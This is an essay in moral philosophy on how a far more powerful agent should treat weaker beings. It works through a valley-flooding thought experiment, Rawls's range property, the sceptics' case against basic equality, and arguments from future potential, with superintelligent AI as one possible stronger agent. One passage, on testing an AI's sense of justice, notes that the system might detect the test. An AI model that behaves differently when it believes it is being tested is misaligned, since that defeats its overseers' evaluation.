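# How a far more capable agent should treat less capable beings: moral equality, future potential and the Golden Rule

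## The question and the terms it needs

Most moral philosophy deals with relations between people of roughly similar abilities. A smaller body of work is about what an agent owes to beings far less intelligent and powerful than itself. Parents face a version of this question with small children, and humans face one with animals. Philosophers also raise it about enhanced humans, extraterrestrials and artificial intelligence, which might be far more capable than ordinary human adults. Much of the debate concerns moral equality, and whether it rests on what a being can do now or on what it could become. Much of the rest concerns reciprocity, best known from the Golden Rule, the principle that people should treat others as they would want to be treated. It is not obvious how such a rule could bind an agent that weaker beings can neither help nor harm.

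### The valley case

Suppose that a stronger agent wants a valley. It could flood the valley to generate power, and the power would be of real value to it. Weaker beings already live there. They feel pain and pleasure, and the flood would destroy their homes. They cannot resist, they have nothing to offer in a bargain, and they cannot follow the reasoning by which the agent reaches its decisions. The agent understands what the flood would do to them and is able to choose otherwise. ("Stronger" and "weaker" refer only to intelligence and power here, and imply nothing about moral worth.)

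What the agent may do could depend on who the inhabitants are, so the case has three versions:

- In the adult version they are ordinary human adults, who make plans and talk to one another, but whose abilities fall far below the agent's and will stay there.
- In the animal version they are animals, which feel and may remember and anticipate, but cannot speak or reason about right and wrong.
- In the child version they are children who will one day match the agent in intelligence and power, provided that it leaves them alone.

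The children and the animals are equally helpless now, so if the agent owes more to the children, helplessness cannot be the reason.

### Three questions that people run together

Do the inhabitants count morally at all? If they do, do they count equally with the stronger agent? What reason does the agent have to act on the answer, when nobody in the valley can force it to?

An argument can settle one of these and leave the others open. Someone may grant that the inhabitants count and still think the agent may flood the valley, because its interests weigh more or because its gain is so large. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Theories of Moral Considerability* (2022) makes the same point about eating meat. A person who accepts that animals deserve moral consideration still has to know whether they have rights, or how to weigh their interests against other interests, before concluding that eating them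 is wrong.

The agent's reason to comply is easy to overlook, because among people of similar strength several reasons usually support the same conduct. Someone who robs a neighbour wrongs the neighbour and also risks revenge, arrest and a bad name. The stronger agent runs none of these risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Grounds of Moral Status* separates reasons to treat a being well for its own sake from reasons that serve somebody else. One self-interested argument, which the entry takes from Joel Feinberg, is that infants who receive no tenderness may grow up to mistreat the rest of us. That gives the agent some reason to be careful in the child version but none in the other two, although the suffering might be just as great.

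Many philosophers would say that the suffering is reason enough. But the rival social contract tradition treats ethics as an agreement for mutual benefit. Peter Singer, in *Practical Ethics* (2011), sums it up as "Don't hit me, and I won't hit you," a summary he admits is far too crude. The inhabitants can't hurt the agent, so they have no such restraint to offer in return. On this view, doubt about the agent's reason to comply becomes doubt about whether the inhabitants fall within ethics at all, which is one way the questions become tangled.

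### Moral status, agents, patients and persons

A being has moral status, or counts morally, if it matters at least to some degree for its own sake. Bostrom and Yudkowsky adapt this definition from the philosopher Frances Kamm in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* and give the example of a rock. Anyone may crush a rock without concern for the rock itself, though there may be other reasons not to, such as that someone owns it. Similarly, an agent that spared the valley only because it enjoyed watching the inhabitants would not be responding to their moral status.

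Philosophers disagree about what moral status involves. Utilitarians judge acts by the total welfare they produce, so for them it means that a being's welfare counts toward that total. The losses of the valley's inhabitants would count, but a large enough benefit to others could outweigh them. Non-utilitarians hold that moral status creates reasons that can conflict with producing the best overall result, and that an agent who ignores those reasons wrongs the being.

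Many non-utilitarians speak of full moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes its core as a very strong presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or interfering with it in similar ways, even to save several others. The presumption may give way in extreme circumstances, such as when a very large number of lives are at stake, but even then there is reason for regret. It does not arise from any contract or relationship, and it binds every moral agent, including the intelligent Martian in one of the entry's examples. The word "full" may mislead, because *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, in the same encyclopedia, notes that it leaves open whether some being could have a higher status.

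In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), Tom Regan describes a moral agent as someone who can use impartial moral principles to work out what they ought to do, and can then freely do it or fail to. A moral patient, for Regan, lacks these abilities. The relation between agents and patients is not reciprocal, because a small child may cause serious harm without doing wrong, but an adult who beats the child does wrong. Floridi and Sanders (2011), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, use "patient" more broadly, for anything that can in principle receive moral action, so in their sense most adults are both agents and patients.

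The broader sense suits the valley better. In the adult version, the inhabitants can keep promises to one another and betray one another, so they are moral agents as much as moral patients, but they cannot affect the stronger agent. Floridi and Sanders consider a pure agent, which could affect the world but never be affected by it, and compare it to Aristotle's God. The agent in the valley is different because it has interests of its own, which something even stronger might one day threaten.

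"Person" is a more awkward term, because some writers use it for a set of abilities and others for a moral standing. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) follow the political philosopher John Rawls, for whom a person has two "moral powers": the ability to have a sense of justice, and the ability to form a view of what is worth pursuing in life, which Rawls calls a conception of the good. On this account, any being with both is a full and equal member of society in questions of political justice. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) uses "person" for a being that deserves the same moral consideration as ordinary humans, perhaps even without the usual abilities to think and act. He is inclined to include all humans from birth, whereas a definition by present abilities would leave newborns out.

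Defining "person" by these abilities is useful because it makes "all persons have full moral status" a claim that needs defending rather than one that is true by definition. The stronger agent and the human adults in the valley are then all persons, however much their abilities differ. Whether they are also equals depends on whether having the moral powers at all matters more than how much of them one has. Rawls thought it did. He relied on what he called a range property, which a being has fully or not at all, depending on whether it falls within a certain range.

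### Equal consideration and equal status

Under Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests, the inhabitants count equally if the agent gives the same weight to the like interests of everyone its actions affect. Singer writes that "an interest is an interest, whoever's interest it may be," so a given amount of pain counts the same in a genius and in a child.

Equal consideration does not require equal treatment. Singer imagines finding two earthquake victims when he has only two shots of morphine. One has a crushed leg and is in agony, while the other has a gashed thigh and is in slight pain. Equal treatment would mean giving each victim one shot. But after one shot, the victim with the crushed leg would still be in much more pain than the other, and a second shot would relieve more pain for her than a first would for the other victim. Giving equal weight to their pain therefore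 means giving her both shots.

In that example, the unequal treatment leaves the victims more nearly equal in well-being than equal treatment would. Unequal treatment does not always have this effect. In a variation on the example, one victim has lost a leg and is in danger of losing a toe from the remaining foot, the other is in danger of losing a leg, and there are supplies to treat only one of them. Treating the second victim does more good, even though that victim is already better off.

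The same reasoning could favour a stronger agent. Shulman and Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. (A "super-patient", by contrast, is a being whose moral status is itself superhuman.) If the agent in the valley were a super-beneficiary, it might gain more from the flood than all the inhabitants together would lose. It could give their interests the same weight as its own and still flood the valley, if equal consideration were the only constraint.

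Beings have equal status when they hold the same basic rights and protections, whatever the difference in their abilities. If the inhabitants had equal status with the agent, their claim not to lose their homes would be as strong as the agent's own claim would be against some greater power. However much the agent stood to gain, that alone would not override their claim. A related idea, the equal wrongness thesis, concerns killing. In the philosopher Jeff McMahan's version, as reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, killing someone with full moral status is equally wrong whatever the victim's age, intelligence or temperament.

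The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* explains that believing in equal moral standing does not on its face rule out even radical inequalities of wealth, so long as they arise within institutions that respect that standing. So the agent might own a hundred other valleys without denying that the inhabitants are its equals.

One can also accept equal consideration and reject identical rights. Singer (1986), in *All Animals Are Equal*, argues for giving equal weight to the interests of animals, but he sees no sense in talking about a pig's right to vote, because a pig cannot vote. Different treatment may also reflect a difference in what is at stake. Bostrom and Yudkowsky mention the view that it is better to save a human than a bird because the human has a more significant interest in going on living, not because the human has higher status. An agent that puts itself ahead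 of the inhabitants might be assuming that it counts for more, or only that it has more to gain. These assumptions need different arguments, and the second at least depends on facts about the agent that somebody could check.

### Intelligence, power and moral worth

Intelligence here means the ability to learn, reason and plan. Power is the ability to bring about what one wants, even against resistance. The two often go together because intelligence helps in getting power, but a brilliant prisoner may have very little power and a dull heir to a throne may have a great deal. Neither is the same as moral worth. A mouse has hardly any of either but, as Singer says, it still has an interest in not being tormented, because it will suffer if it is.

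Thomas Jefferson made a similar point about rights in 1809. In *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Henri Grégoire*, he wrote to the French bishop about the abilities of Black people and maintained that whatever their degree of talent, "it is no measure of their rights". His example was Isaac Newton, whose superior understanding did not make him lord of other people's persons or property. The principle did not depend on a belief in equal talents, and later that year, in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Joel Barlow (October 8, 1809)*, Jefferson rejected Grégoire's view that race has no bearing on intelligence. The principle also did little to restrain Jefferson, who continued to hold people in slavery.

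Singer develops the argument with an imaginary society that ranks its members by intelligence test. Those who score above 125 may own slaves, those between 100 and 125 are free but may not own slaves, and those below 100 are slaves. Because this society sorts people as individuals, it can't be criticised with the common defence of racial equality that abilities differ between individuals and not between races. Singer objects that a difference in ability is not a logically compelling reason to give people's interests different weight. Slavery frustrates the slaves' interests in avoiding pain, caring for their children and pursuing their own projects, and these interests don't depend on a test score.

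This shows that superior intelligence does not by itself entail superior worth, but it does not rule out a connection between them. Someone who favours the hierarchy could add a premise, for instance that a being's moral status comes from its ability to reason and increases with that ability. Singer would reject this premise, but he would need a further argument against it.

"Moral worth" can also mean how good an agent is, rather than how much it counts, and intelligence does not guarantee goodness either. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) examines how an artificial superintelligence that is sentient (able to feel) might regard people. It does not assume that intelligence, sentience and morality are correlated, and it gives low confidence to the hypothesis that more sentient beings would be morally better. Power may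 corrupt, and a system could become very powerful without becoming more conscious. The inhabitants of the valley would therefore be unwise to expect kindness from the agent just because it is intelligent.

### Real and imagined cases

Van Belle lists several partial analogies for the relationship between superintelligent AI and humans: parents and children, humans and animals, extraterrestrials and humans, and biologically enhanced humans and everyone else. Each is itself a case of a stronger agent dealing with weaker ones, but each has features that the valley lacks.

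Parents have a special obligation to their own child beyond what they owe any child, and they were once children themselves. The agent in the valley may have neither connection to the people there. Human treatment of animals is the closest real parallel in one respect, since animals cannot bargain with us or hold us accountable. But unlike animals, the human adults in the valley can reason about justice, so applying a conclusion about how humans may treat animals to how the agent may treat humans requires further argument.

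Enhanced humans, whose abilities technology would have raised far above the present range, would come from among the people they surpassed and might share families and laws with them. Extraterrestrials would share no history with humans. Superintelligent AI differs from both because the weaker party might have built the stronger one, and because it is very uncertain what, if anything, such a system would experience. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI system without sentience could in principle be a person, while Schwitzgebel assumes that any system entirely without conscious experience would fall far short of being one. An AI that wanted the valley might therefore be a super-beneficiary, or it might feel nothing when it flooded the valley.

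## Whether equality can rest on present capacities

The stronger agent and the human adults in the valley can all reason, make plans and ask what justice requires, but the agent is far better at all three. If abilities like these give a being its moral status, the agent's greater abilities would seem to give it a higher status, and with it a better claim to the valley. The same problem arises among humans, who differ in how well they reason and how much they care for others.

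### The variations objection

Floris (2023), in *Contingency, arbitrariness, and the basis of moral equality*, calls this difficulty the variations objection. As a numbered argument, it goes like this:

1. A being has moral status because it has a certain capacity, such as the capacity to reason.
2. That capacity comes in degrees, and some beings have more of it than others.
3. If a being has moral status because of a capacity, then, other things being equal, a being with more of the capacity has a higher status.
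4. Therefore, other things being equal, beings that differ in the capacity differ in moral status.

Step 1 is plausible because something must explain why humans are one another's equals but, as most people assume, not the equals of mice. In *The Problem of Basic Equality*, Kirby (2024) looks for the explanation in an ordinary fact about a being, combined with a general moral principle. For example, a woman has moral worth because she can reason and anything that can reason has moral worth. This shows that everyone who can reason has some moral worth, but not that everyone has the same amount. Some philosophers use no such basis and instead treat equality, for instance, as a fact with no explanation or as something people choose to assume about one another. Kirby thinks their critics have already answered them.

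Step 2 is hard to deny, because people differ in all the capacities usually proposed as the basis of equality, including rationality, intelligence, empathy, sentience and a sense of justice.

Most of the dispute is about step 3. The philosopher Richard Arneson speaks of a "pressure of reason" to accept it. If the ability to reason gives a being worth, then reasoning better should presumably give it more. Louis Pojman, whom Kirby quotes, thought that if reason is what makes us valuable, "the more of it the better". The words "other things being equal" leave room for a rebuttal, but anyone who believes in equality has to supply one.

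### Rawls's range property

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) accepts that equality rests on natural capacities but denies that basic rights must vary with them. The relevant capacities are two moral powers, the capacity to have a conception of the good and the capacity to have a sense of justice (a normally effective desire to act on the principles of justice). Anyone who has these powers to a minimum degree has a claim to equal justice. Rawls sets the minimum low and holds that no race or recognised group of human beings fails to meet it.

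Rawls treats a capacity for a sense of justice above the minimum as a natural asset like any other talent. Someone unusually impartial may make a better judge and deserve whatever benefits properly go with the job, but that person has no more basic liberty than anyone else.

This is where the range property comes in. Rawls illustrates it with the points inside a circle. Some lie near the centre and some near the edge, but no point inside the circle is more inside it than another. Being inside is therefore something that all these points share equally, even though their positions differ. If c(x) is how much of the capacity a being x has, and t is the minimum, the property is:

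R(x) = 1 if c(x) is at least t, and R(x) = 0 if c(x) is less than t.

Suppose the minimum is 20. The table compares the range property with a rule that makes status proportional to capacity, with the status of the being that scores 40 set to 1.

| Being | Capacity c(x) | Range property R(x) | Status if proportional to capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A being with only the beginnings of the moral powers | 15 | 0 | 0.375 |
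| An adult in the valley | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| A more able adult in the valley | 90 | 1 | 2.25 |
| The stronger agent | 10,000 | 1 | 250 |

The scores are invented, and a single score is a simplification, since each moral power would need its own minimum. Still, they show how unusual the range property is. A being that goes from 15 to 20 gains equal moral status, but going from 40 to 10,000 adds nothing to that status. The agent would count for 250 times as much as one of the inhabitants under the proportional rule, but the two are equals under Rawls's rule.

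Many people have thought that natural differences must lead to unequal rights, and Rawls suspects that this is because they assume the point of morality is to maximise something. If the aim is the greatest total satisfaction, differences in capacity can justify unequal rights, as they could if the agent were a super-beneficiary. Rawls's own theory, justice as fairness, does not tell anyone to maximise, so it does not give this reason to look for differences in capacity. But the absence of this reason is not itself a reason to ignore the differences.

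Rawls also considers basing equality on a presumption instead of natural capacities: people should treat one another alike unless they have a good reason not to. He objects that slave and caste societies could satisfy this presumption, because it doesn't limit what counts as a good reason. The stronger agent could satisfy it too, by giving its score of 10,000 as the reason it should have the valley. People would also still need a way to decide which creatures the presumption covers.

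### Why this minimum, and why nothing above it

Geoffrey Cupit, whom Floris quotes, asks why passing a threshold should settle a being's status when everything it has beyond the threshold is redundant. A defender of the threshold has to explain both why the line falls where it does and why nothing above it affects status.

Kirby points out that for any range someone proposes, someone else can propose a slightly different one and ask what makes the first one special. The choice matters in the valley, where the adult who scores 40 is no longer an equal if the minimum is 50, and the agent has no equals if it is 100. Rawls admits that the idea of moral personality (having the two moral powers) is vague, but says that people should not confuse vagueness with the view that rights vary with capacity. This is a fair reply to someone who asks whether the minimum is 20 or 21, but it does not explain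 why there should be a minimum anywhere in that region.

One possible explanation comes from the original position, Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own talents or place in society. Since they might have modest talents, they have reason to choose principles that give everyone above the minimum the same rights. Andersson, in *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality*, thinks this explanation would be circular. Rawls designs the original position to reflect the equality of persons, so it cannot also show that they are equal.

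A more promising idea is that differences above the minimum are a matter of luck. Nobody earned the genes or upbringing that led to a score of 90 rather than 40. Rawls compares a superior capacity to other advantages in the natural lottery, and the philosopher Thomas Christiano likens such differences to natural talents. Race and gender are accidents of birth that should not affect anyone's standing, so perhaps cleverness should not affect it either.

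Floris objects that reaching the minimum is also a matter of luck. No one earned a score of 20 rather than 15. If luck makes the difference between 40 and 90 irrelevant, it should also make the difference between 15 and 20 irrelevant, leaving nothing for status to depend on.

Floris considers two replies. The first is that being a person at all is less accidental than having some exact level of ability, because a person could more easily have been a little cleverer or duller than not a person. But this is a difference of degree, so it would only justify giving less weight to variations above the minimum, not ignoring them. Being a person is also more accidental for some people than for others. If two infants both grow up to reach the minimum, one of them despite a severe cognitive disability, that child could much more easily have failed to reach it.

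The other reply, which Christiano suggests, is that crossing the minimum changes what kind of being someone is, whereas changes above it leave them the same individual. Floris doubts this with the example of Sara, who has highly developed moral and intellectual capacities and a complex plan of life. It is at least unclear whether she would still be Sara if she could grasp only a few principles of justice and make only simple choices. It is even less clear whether a human whom technology had raised from 40 to 10,000 would still be the same individual. If changes above the minimum can be as deep as changes across it, they cannot be dismissed as too shallow to matter.

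Andersson narrows the question. He reads Rawls as concerned only with distributive justice, meaning fair terms for sharing the benefits and burdens of social cooperation. To take part in such cooperation, a being must understand common rules and be willing to follow them, which is roughly what it means to have a sense of justice. The minimum is then the ability to take part in the cooperation that raises the question of fair terms. This also weakens the case for counting differences above the minimum, because Andersson does not claim that the capacity confers status by being valuable. Similarly, anyone who can follow the rules of chess can take part in a game, and a grandmaster is no more a participant than a beginner.

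Luck egalitarians, who think it unjust for people to be worse off than others through bad luck, would object that someone born with severe cognitive impairment has a claim on the rest of us even if they cannot cooperate in this way. Andersson agrees that they may have such a claim, but assigns it to another part of justice, such as compensation or assistance. Christie Hartley argues that people can cooperate without following shared principles, so long as they recognise and respond to one another, as people with severe mental disabilities do when they contribute companionship to a family. Andersson treats this as a separate practice with its own principles.

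Andersson's defence seems to merit more than the quick dismissal Rawls usually gets, but he says himself that it would be implausible as an account of all morality, or even of all justice. If the agent and the adults in the valley ran a power station together, the agent's brilliance would give it no higher standing when they divided the proceeds. But the agent wants to flood their homes, and a theory of fair shares among partners does not settle whether it may do that.

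### Looking for a property that does not come in degrees

According to Kirby, philosophers who say they are defending a range property are often defending what Kirby calls a bare property. Being more than ten metres long is a range property because it requires a length within certain limits, whereas having a length at all is a bare property because any length will do.

Christiano, for example, bases equality on the capacity to reflect on the norms that govern one's behaviour and beliefs, a capacity other higher mammals do not seem to have. It may depend on more general reasoning abilities, so that a being scoring 15 on those abilities has none of it and a being scoring 20 has a little. If so, the minimum is no longer arbitrary, because a new ability appears there.

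Kirby replies that the ability to reflect on norms also comes in degrees. The agent has far more of it than the adults do, so step 3 of the variations objection applies to reflection just as it did to reasoning. Christiano thinks that rational beings have a right not to be used merely as a means. Kirby asks why a greater capacity to reflect should not bring a greater such right, and observes that hierarchies in which some people may use others have arguably been the dominant political theory in history.

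Tom Parr and Adam Slavny have a better answer. They base equality on people's interest in directing their own lives, which they argue is an interest in exercising a capacity at all, not in exercising it well. Someone with simple plans may care as much about running her own life as someone with elaborate ones, and a flood would ruin both their plans. Kirby objects that this assumes what needs proof, since a being with more coherent and better thought-out goals might have a greater interest in pursuing them. That is possible, but Kirby gives no argument for it. Neither side has shown how the interest relates to the capacity.

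Jeremy Waldron defends basic equality in *What Makes Us Equal?*. He means that people have equal worth and dignity, which is different from how equal they are on the surface. He builds on Rawls's idea but looks to several properties rather than one, including reason, personal autonomy, moral thought and action, and the capacity for love. A being might do well on one of these scales and poorly on another, which makes it harder to construct a single ranking of persons. However, this would not help the inhabitants against an agent that surpassed them on every scale.

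Kirby discusses two of Waldron's historical examples, which show that whether beings count as equals depends on the property one chooses. For Thomas Hobbes, people are equals because each is a mortal threat that the others cannot afford to dismiss. The stronger agent can dismiss the threat from everyone in the valley, so on this basis they are not its equals. For John Locke, the relevant property is the ability to know God through abstract thought, and the adults may have some of that ability however far the agent exceeds them. Kirby reads Waldron's own defence as ultimately religious. A religious basis avoids the assumption that people must have the relevant property to different degrees, but it will persuade only those who accept the religion.

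Waldron also notes that a range may have an upper limit. This limit would be a second threshold, above the one that humans pass, and an agent scoring 10,000 might exceed it and so fall outside the range of persons.

### Opacity respect

Ian Carter argues that people should ignore differences in capacity above the minimum because taking them into account would be disrespectful. In his view, respecting persons means declining to look behind their outward agency, which he calls opacity respect. Once someone meets the minimum, others should not assess how well that person reasons or deliberates. An official who graded citizens' judgement before deciding how much liberty to allow them would fail to respect them, even if the grades were accurate.

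There are several objections:

- Kirby argues that the duty might be stronger toward some people than others. If its purpose is to protect agency, and agency is valuable, then there is more to protect in a person who has more of it.
- Part of Carter's case is that looking too closely into people would explain away the agency that makes praise, blame and resentment appropriate. Kirby points to the common law defence of provocation, which reduces murder to manslaughter when the killer suddenly lost self-control. The court looks inside the defendant and still holds the defendant responsible.
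- Gabriel Wollner objects that helping people often requires attention to what they lack. If opacity respect forbids compensating them for such deficits, he thinks, so much the worse for opacity respect.
- Floris adds that children have a right to nurture, protection and education, which adults cannot provide while keeping a respectful distance. Opacity respect may suit competent adults, but it does not explain why children are equals.

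Christopher Bennett defends Carter on the second point, arguing that defences such as provocation only settle whether someone did the act in the full sense, which is compatible with respecting that person's agency. Kirby agrees that it is compatible, but replies that courts settle the question by examining how much control the person had, which opacity respect forbids. Kirby's argument seems stronger.

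Floris keeps the structure of Carter's theory but does not insist on opacity. Equality rests, in this view, on some moral attitude that we owe to persons and that requires us to disregard differences above the minimum. The attitude must fit the property that gives persons their status, as praise fits someone commendable. It must also be basic enough not to give way whenever it conflicts with other duties, and it must not presuppose equality, or the explanation would be circular. This usefully describes what a defence of Rawls would need, but Floris does not name an attitude that meets all three conditions. Floris also does not say where the minimum should lie, regarding that as a separate problem about who is included.

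Carter's view also seems to require that people can choose whether to look at each other's capacities. The stronger agent may have no such choice, because a short conversation might reveal how far an inhabitant can reason, just as an adult cannot help noticing that a toddler does not understand money. If opacity respect means not finding out, the agent cannot comply, and it is odd to say it has a duty it cannot perform.

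The agent could still refuse to act on what it sees. A judge who hears inadmissible evidence can leave it out of the verdict, and a teacher who knows which pupil is cleverest can give every pupil the same time to speak. Opacity respect is still possible in this sense, but there is less reason for it. Carter connects opacity with outward dignity, and the inhabitants have already lost some of that dignity if the agent can see their capacities at a glance. The agent therefore needs another reason to disregard what it knows. That reason can't be that the inhabitants are its equals, because opacity respect was meant to explain their equality.

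Some uses of the knowledge would be desirable, because the agent has to know what the inhabitants can understand to warn them of danger or ask for their consent. A more workable rule might let the agent use the knowledge for their benefit but not to lower their standing. This rule is weaker than Carter's and leaves the variations objection unanswered.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics about equality can point out that each proposed all-or-nothing property either depends on a capacity that comes in degrees or introduces a new one, and that each justification of the minimum either assumes equality or applies only to part of morality. Arneson concludes that no rationale for a threshold "would be remotely credible", and Andersson, who defends Rawls, concedes that this may be right about morality as a whole. Lipshitz, in *Binary Properties as the Basis of Equality*, reports a further complaint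 that a proper defence needs a morally significant property that can vary among humans but does not. On this view, an all-or-nothing property makes equality too easy to establish, because everyone who has the property has it equally.

The sceptic can also explain why people might believe in equality even if it were false. Humans fall within a fairly narrow band of ability, and the history of ranking them is terrible, so treating them as equals is wise policy whether or not they are. This explanation is more troubling once a far more capable agent is involved. Treating ability scores of 40 and 90 as equal may be harmless rounding, but it is much harder to say that about 40 and 10,000. If equality among humans was only ever an approximation, there is no reason to expect it to hold between humans and such an agent.

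However, the subtitle of one of Arneson's papers, "Neither Acceptable nor Rejectable", suggests that he finds equality hard to give up. Stan Husi goes further and argues that we are almost certainly not moral equals. Kirby cites Husi among those who think that many of the rights people call egalitarian can be justified without equality. Even if the inhabitants had a lower status than the agent, they might have a right not to lose their homes simply because losing them would be so bad.

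The sceptics' argument also supports a weaker conclusion than it may seem to. Under step 3, more capacity brings higher status, but status need not rise in proportion. Suppose that a being's status is c(x) divided by c(x) + 20, which always rises with capacity but never reaches 1. The adult scoring 40 then has a status of about 0.67, the adult scoring 90 has about 0.82, and the agent has just under 1. The agent outranks both adults, but it counts for only about one and a half times as much as the first, not 250 times as much. To conclude that the agent may sacrifice the whole valley for its own convenience, a sceptic would need to show that status rises steeply at very high levels of capacity, and the pressure of reason alone does not establish that.

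### Starting from relations or from effort

Andrea Sangiovanni begins with the wrong of treating others as inferiors, rather than deriving how people should treat one another from a feature that makes them equals. He bases people's equality on that wrong, which he explains through the rejection of cruelty. The size of the gap between the agent and the inhabitants would then matter much less, since nobody has to find a quantity that they share.

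But if the inhabitants really had a lower moral status, treating them as inferiors might seem accurate. Sangiovanni can answer that cruelty is wrong whatever the victim's status, as it is when someone torments a dog. This protects the inhabitants from cruelty, but the agent might move them gently to another valley, without contempt, and flood their own. Whether this would still treat them as inferiors depends on what they are entitled to, which is close to what the theory needed to explain. Waldron (2024) raises a related difficulty in *Basic and Relational Equality*, arguing that relational equality, a social ideal about how people stand toward one another, is important but still requires basic equality as a foundation.

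Kirby's own suggestion is to use the differences in capacity instead of ignoring them. It comes from an early paper by Herbert Spiegelberg, who thought that the moral value of an effort depends on how much of their ability people use, not on how much they have. Let r be the greatest ethical value that a being is able to achieve, and e the value it does achieve. Its moral performance is then m = e/r. Suppose that r is 40 for one of the inhabitants and 10,000 for the agent. If the inhabitant achieves 30 and the agent 5,000, the agent has done far more good, but the inhabitant has the better moral performance, at 0.75 against 0.5. Each of them could have reached any level from 0 to 1, and in that respect they are equals. (Kirby calls this relative potential, but it refers to what a being can do with its present abilities, not to abilities it might develop later.)

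This is the only proposal here that accepts step 3 and still arrives at an equality. Kirby writes about humans, but the formula sets no upper limit on r, so it extends easily to the stronger agent. It is harder to get from an equal chance of moral success to equal protection against a flood. Kirby tentatively suggests, as a direction for further work, that equally good efforts should have equal weight in the world, and compares a national leader with an equally virtuous villager whose limited abilities kept her life small. This might give the agent a reason to widen the inhabitants' opportunities, but it is less clear why the flood would wrong them as equals.

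### Who falls within the range

Resting equality on a capacity excludes any being that lacks it. *Artificial Persons*, a 2026 paper by Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, considers whether this approach might also include beings that feel nothing. They work from Rawls's later book, *Political Liberalism*, which treats the two moral powers as both necessary and sufficient for equal standing, whereas *A Theory of Justice* claims only that they are sufficient. The later book also avoids taking sides on disputed questions such as the nature of the mind, because citizens with very different philosophies must be able to accept its account of justice.

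Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that the sense of justice involves understanding principles and applying them to cases, which are intellectual tasks that need no feelings. Rawls also requires people to act *from* the principles and not merely in line with them. Although this sounds like a demand for a certain inner motive, they read him as concerned about citizens who comply only while it suits them. On this reading, he requires a commitment that holds even when breaking the rules would benefit the person, and a system without feelings could have one. They suggest testing for this by simulating a vote and checking whether the system behaves the same way in the majority as in the minority, though they recognise that it might notice the test. The valley would also test the stronger agent's commitment, since nobody there can punish it for breaking the rules.

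In discussing the conception of the good, Rawls does not say that a good life must consist of pleasant experiences. An artist may live for her work rather than her own happiness, and a system without feelings might similarly aim to acquire knowledge or develop its abilities. One objection is that nothing can go well or badly for such a system. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that only some theories of welfare tie it to experience, and that a conception of the person meant for all reasonable citizens cannot favour those theories over the others.

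That reply works against someone who wants to keep Rawls's framework and add a requirement of sentience, but it does not prove that anything matters to a being without feelings. Someone sure that only sentient beings can be wronged may see the argument as a reason to abandon the framework, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar count this among the defensible responses. They tentatively prefer to accept artificial persons and rethink what persons of such different kinds would owe one another, without simply giving artificial persons the same rights as humans. They do not believe that current AI systems have the two powers, and they expect that producing a system that did would take deliberate design.

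Their argument changes who belongs in the earlier table. General intelligence is not the capacity that counts, so a stronger agent that scored 10,000 for reasoning but had no capacity for a sense of justice would fall outside the range. An agent with both powers but no feelings would be included, and it and the adults in the valley could make claims of justice against each other.

Newborn children do not yet have either power, but Rawls includes them because they have the potential for both. The animals in the valley have neither the powers nor the potential, although they would suffer in the flood and the unfeeling agent would not. Rawls thinks that strict justice does not extend to animals, but that their capacity for pleasure and pain clearly imposes duties of compassion and humanity, which he leaves outside his theory.

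## Whether equality can rest on future potential

Rawls defines moral personality as a potential that people ordinarily realise in due course. He holds that anyone with this potential has a claim to the full protection of justice, even if they have not yet developed it. He argues this partly because most people already think infants have basic rights, which parents and guardians exercise for them. He also wants accidents to influence the principles of justice as little as possible, and a person's age looks like such an accident.

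In the valley, potential could matter in two ways. If equality depends on reaching a minimum, the children need only the potential to become ordinary persons, and it makes no difference that they will later match the agent. But if status keeps rising with capacity, as sceptics about equality think, and potential counts as much as present ability, then only those with the potential to reach the agent's level would be its equals. The children would outrank the adults raising them, whose abilities will never grow. Few people would accept that, so potential is more plausible as a way of reaching the minimum than as a way of ranking those above it.

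### Four kinds of potential

Much of the literature on potential is about abortion, but the arguments also apply to infants, and to the children in the valley if they are very young. Warren (1977), in *Do Potential People Have Moral Rights?*, defines a potential person as something that is not yet a person but could develop into one under biologically or technologically possible conditions. This is broad enough to need some distinctions:

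- Mere possibility is the weakest kind. Manninen (2007), in *Revisiting the argument from fetal potential*, gives the example of a kitten, which might possibly become a fur coat. Nobody who argues from potential has this in mind.
- Identity-preserving potential belongs to a being that would still exist after the change. McMahan (2002), in *The Ethics of Killing*, contrasts Prince Charles, who would still be himself as king, with a desk that a wood chipper turns into sawdust.
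- Inborn potential comes from a being's own constitution. A caterpillar becomes a butterfly if it lives long enough, and an infant becomes a person if it gets ordinary care.
- Conferred potential exists only because someone else could intervene. A dog would have it if gene therapy could give the dog a human mind.

Identity matters because a being can normally benefit only from a future in which it still exists. A being can remain the same individual while realizing either inborn or conferred potential, and the line between the two is hard to draw. McMahan imagines a child born without eyes a thousand years ago, who seems to have had no potential for sight, and a similar child born where surgeons routinely transplant eyes, who seems to have it, though the two children are internally alike. Defining inborn potential as whatever a being would develop in its normal environment doesn't give a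 fixed line, because medicine keeps changing what is normal. For example, babies with certain heart defects that would have killed them a century ago can now grow up.

A better test is whether the being has an internal programme for building the physical basis of the capacity. An infant has a programme that builds the kind of brain a person needs, and a dog does not. But some cases are unclear. McMahan describes a fetus whose brain is developing normally except that it lacks one chemical, without which it will never think better than a chimpanzee. The fetus has the inborn potential to become a person if the chemical is like food, but not if it is part of the brain's machinery. It would be odd for the fetus's moral status to depend on which description is right.

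### From potential to present rights

Manninen sets out the standard argument from potential in three premises and a conclusion:

1. All innocent persons have a moral right to life.
2. Since all innocent persons have this right, all potential innocent persons have it too.
3. A human fetus is a potential innocent person.
4. Therefore a human fetus has a moral right to life.

The same argument applies to a newborn. Nearly all the controversy is about the second premise. Joel Feinberg objected that someone who may later qualify for a right has only a potential right until then. At six, Jimmy Carter was a potential president of the United States, but he had no authority over the army. Singer made the same point about Prince Charles, who did not have the rights of a king while he was heir to the throne.

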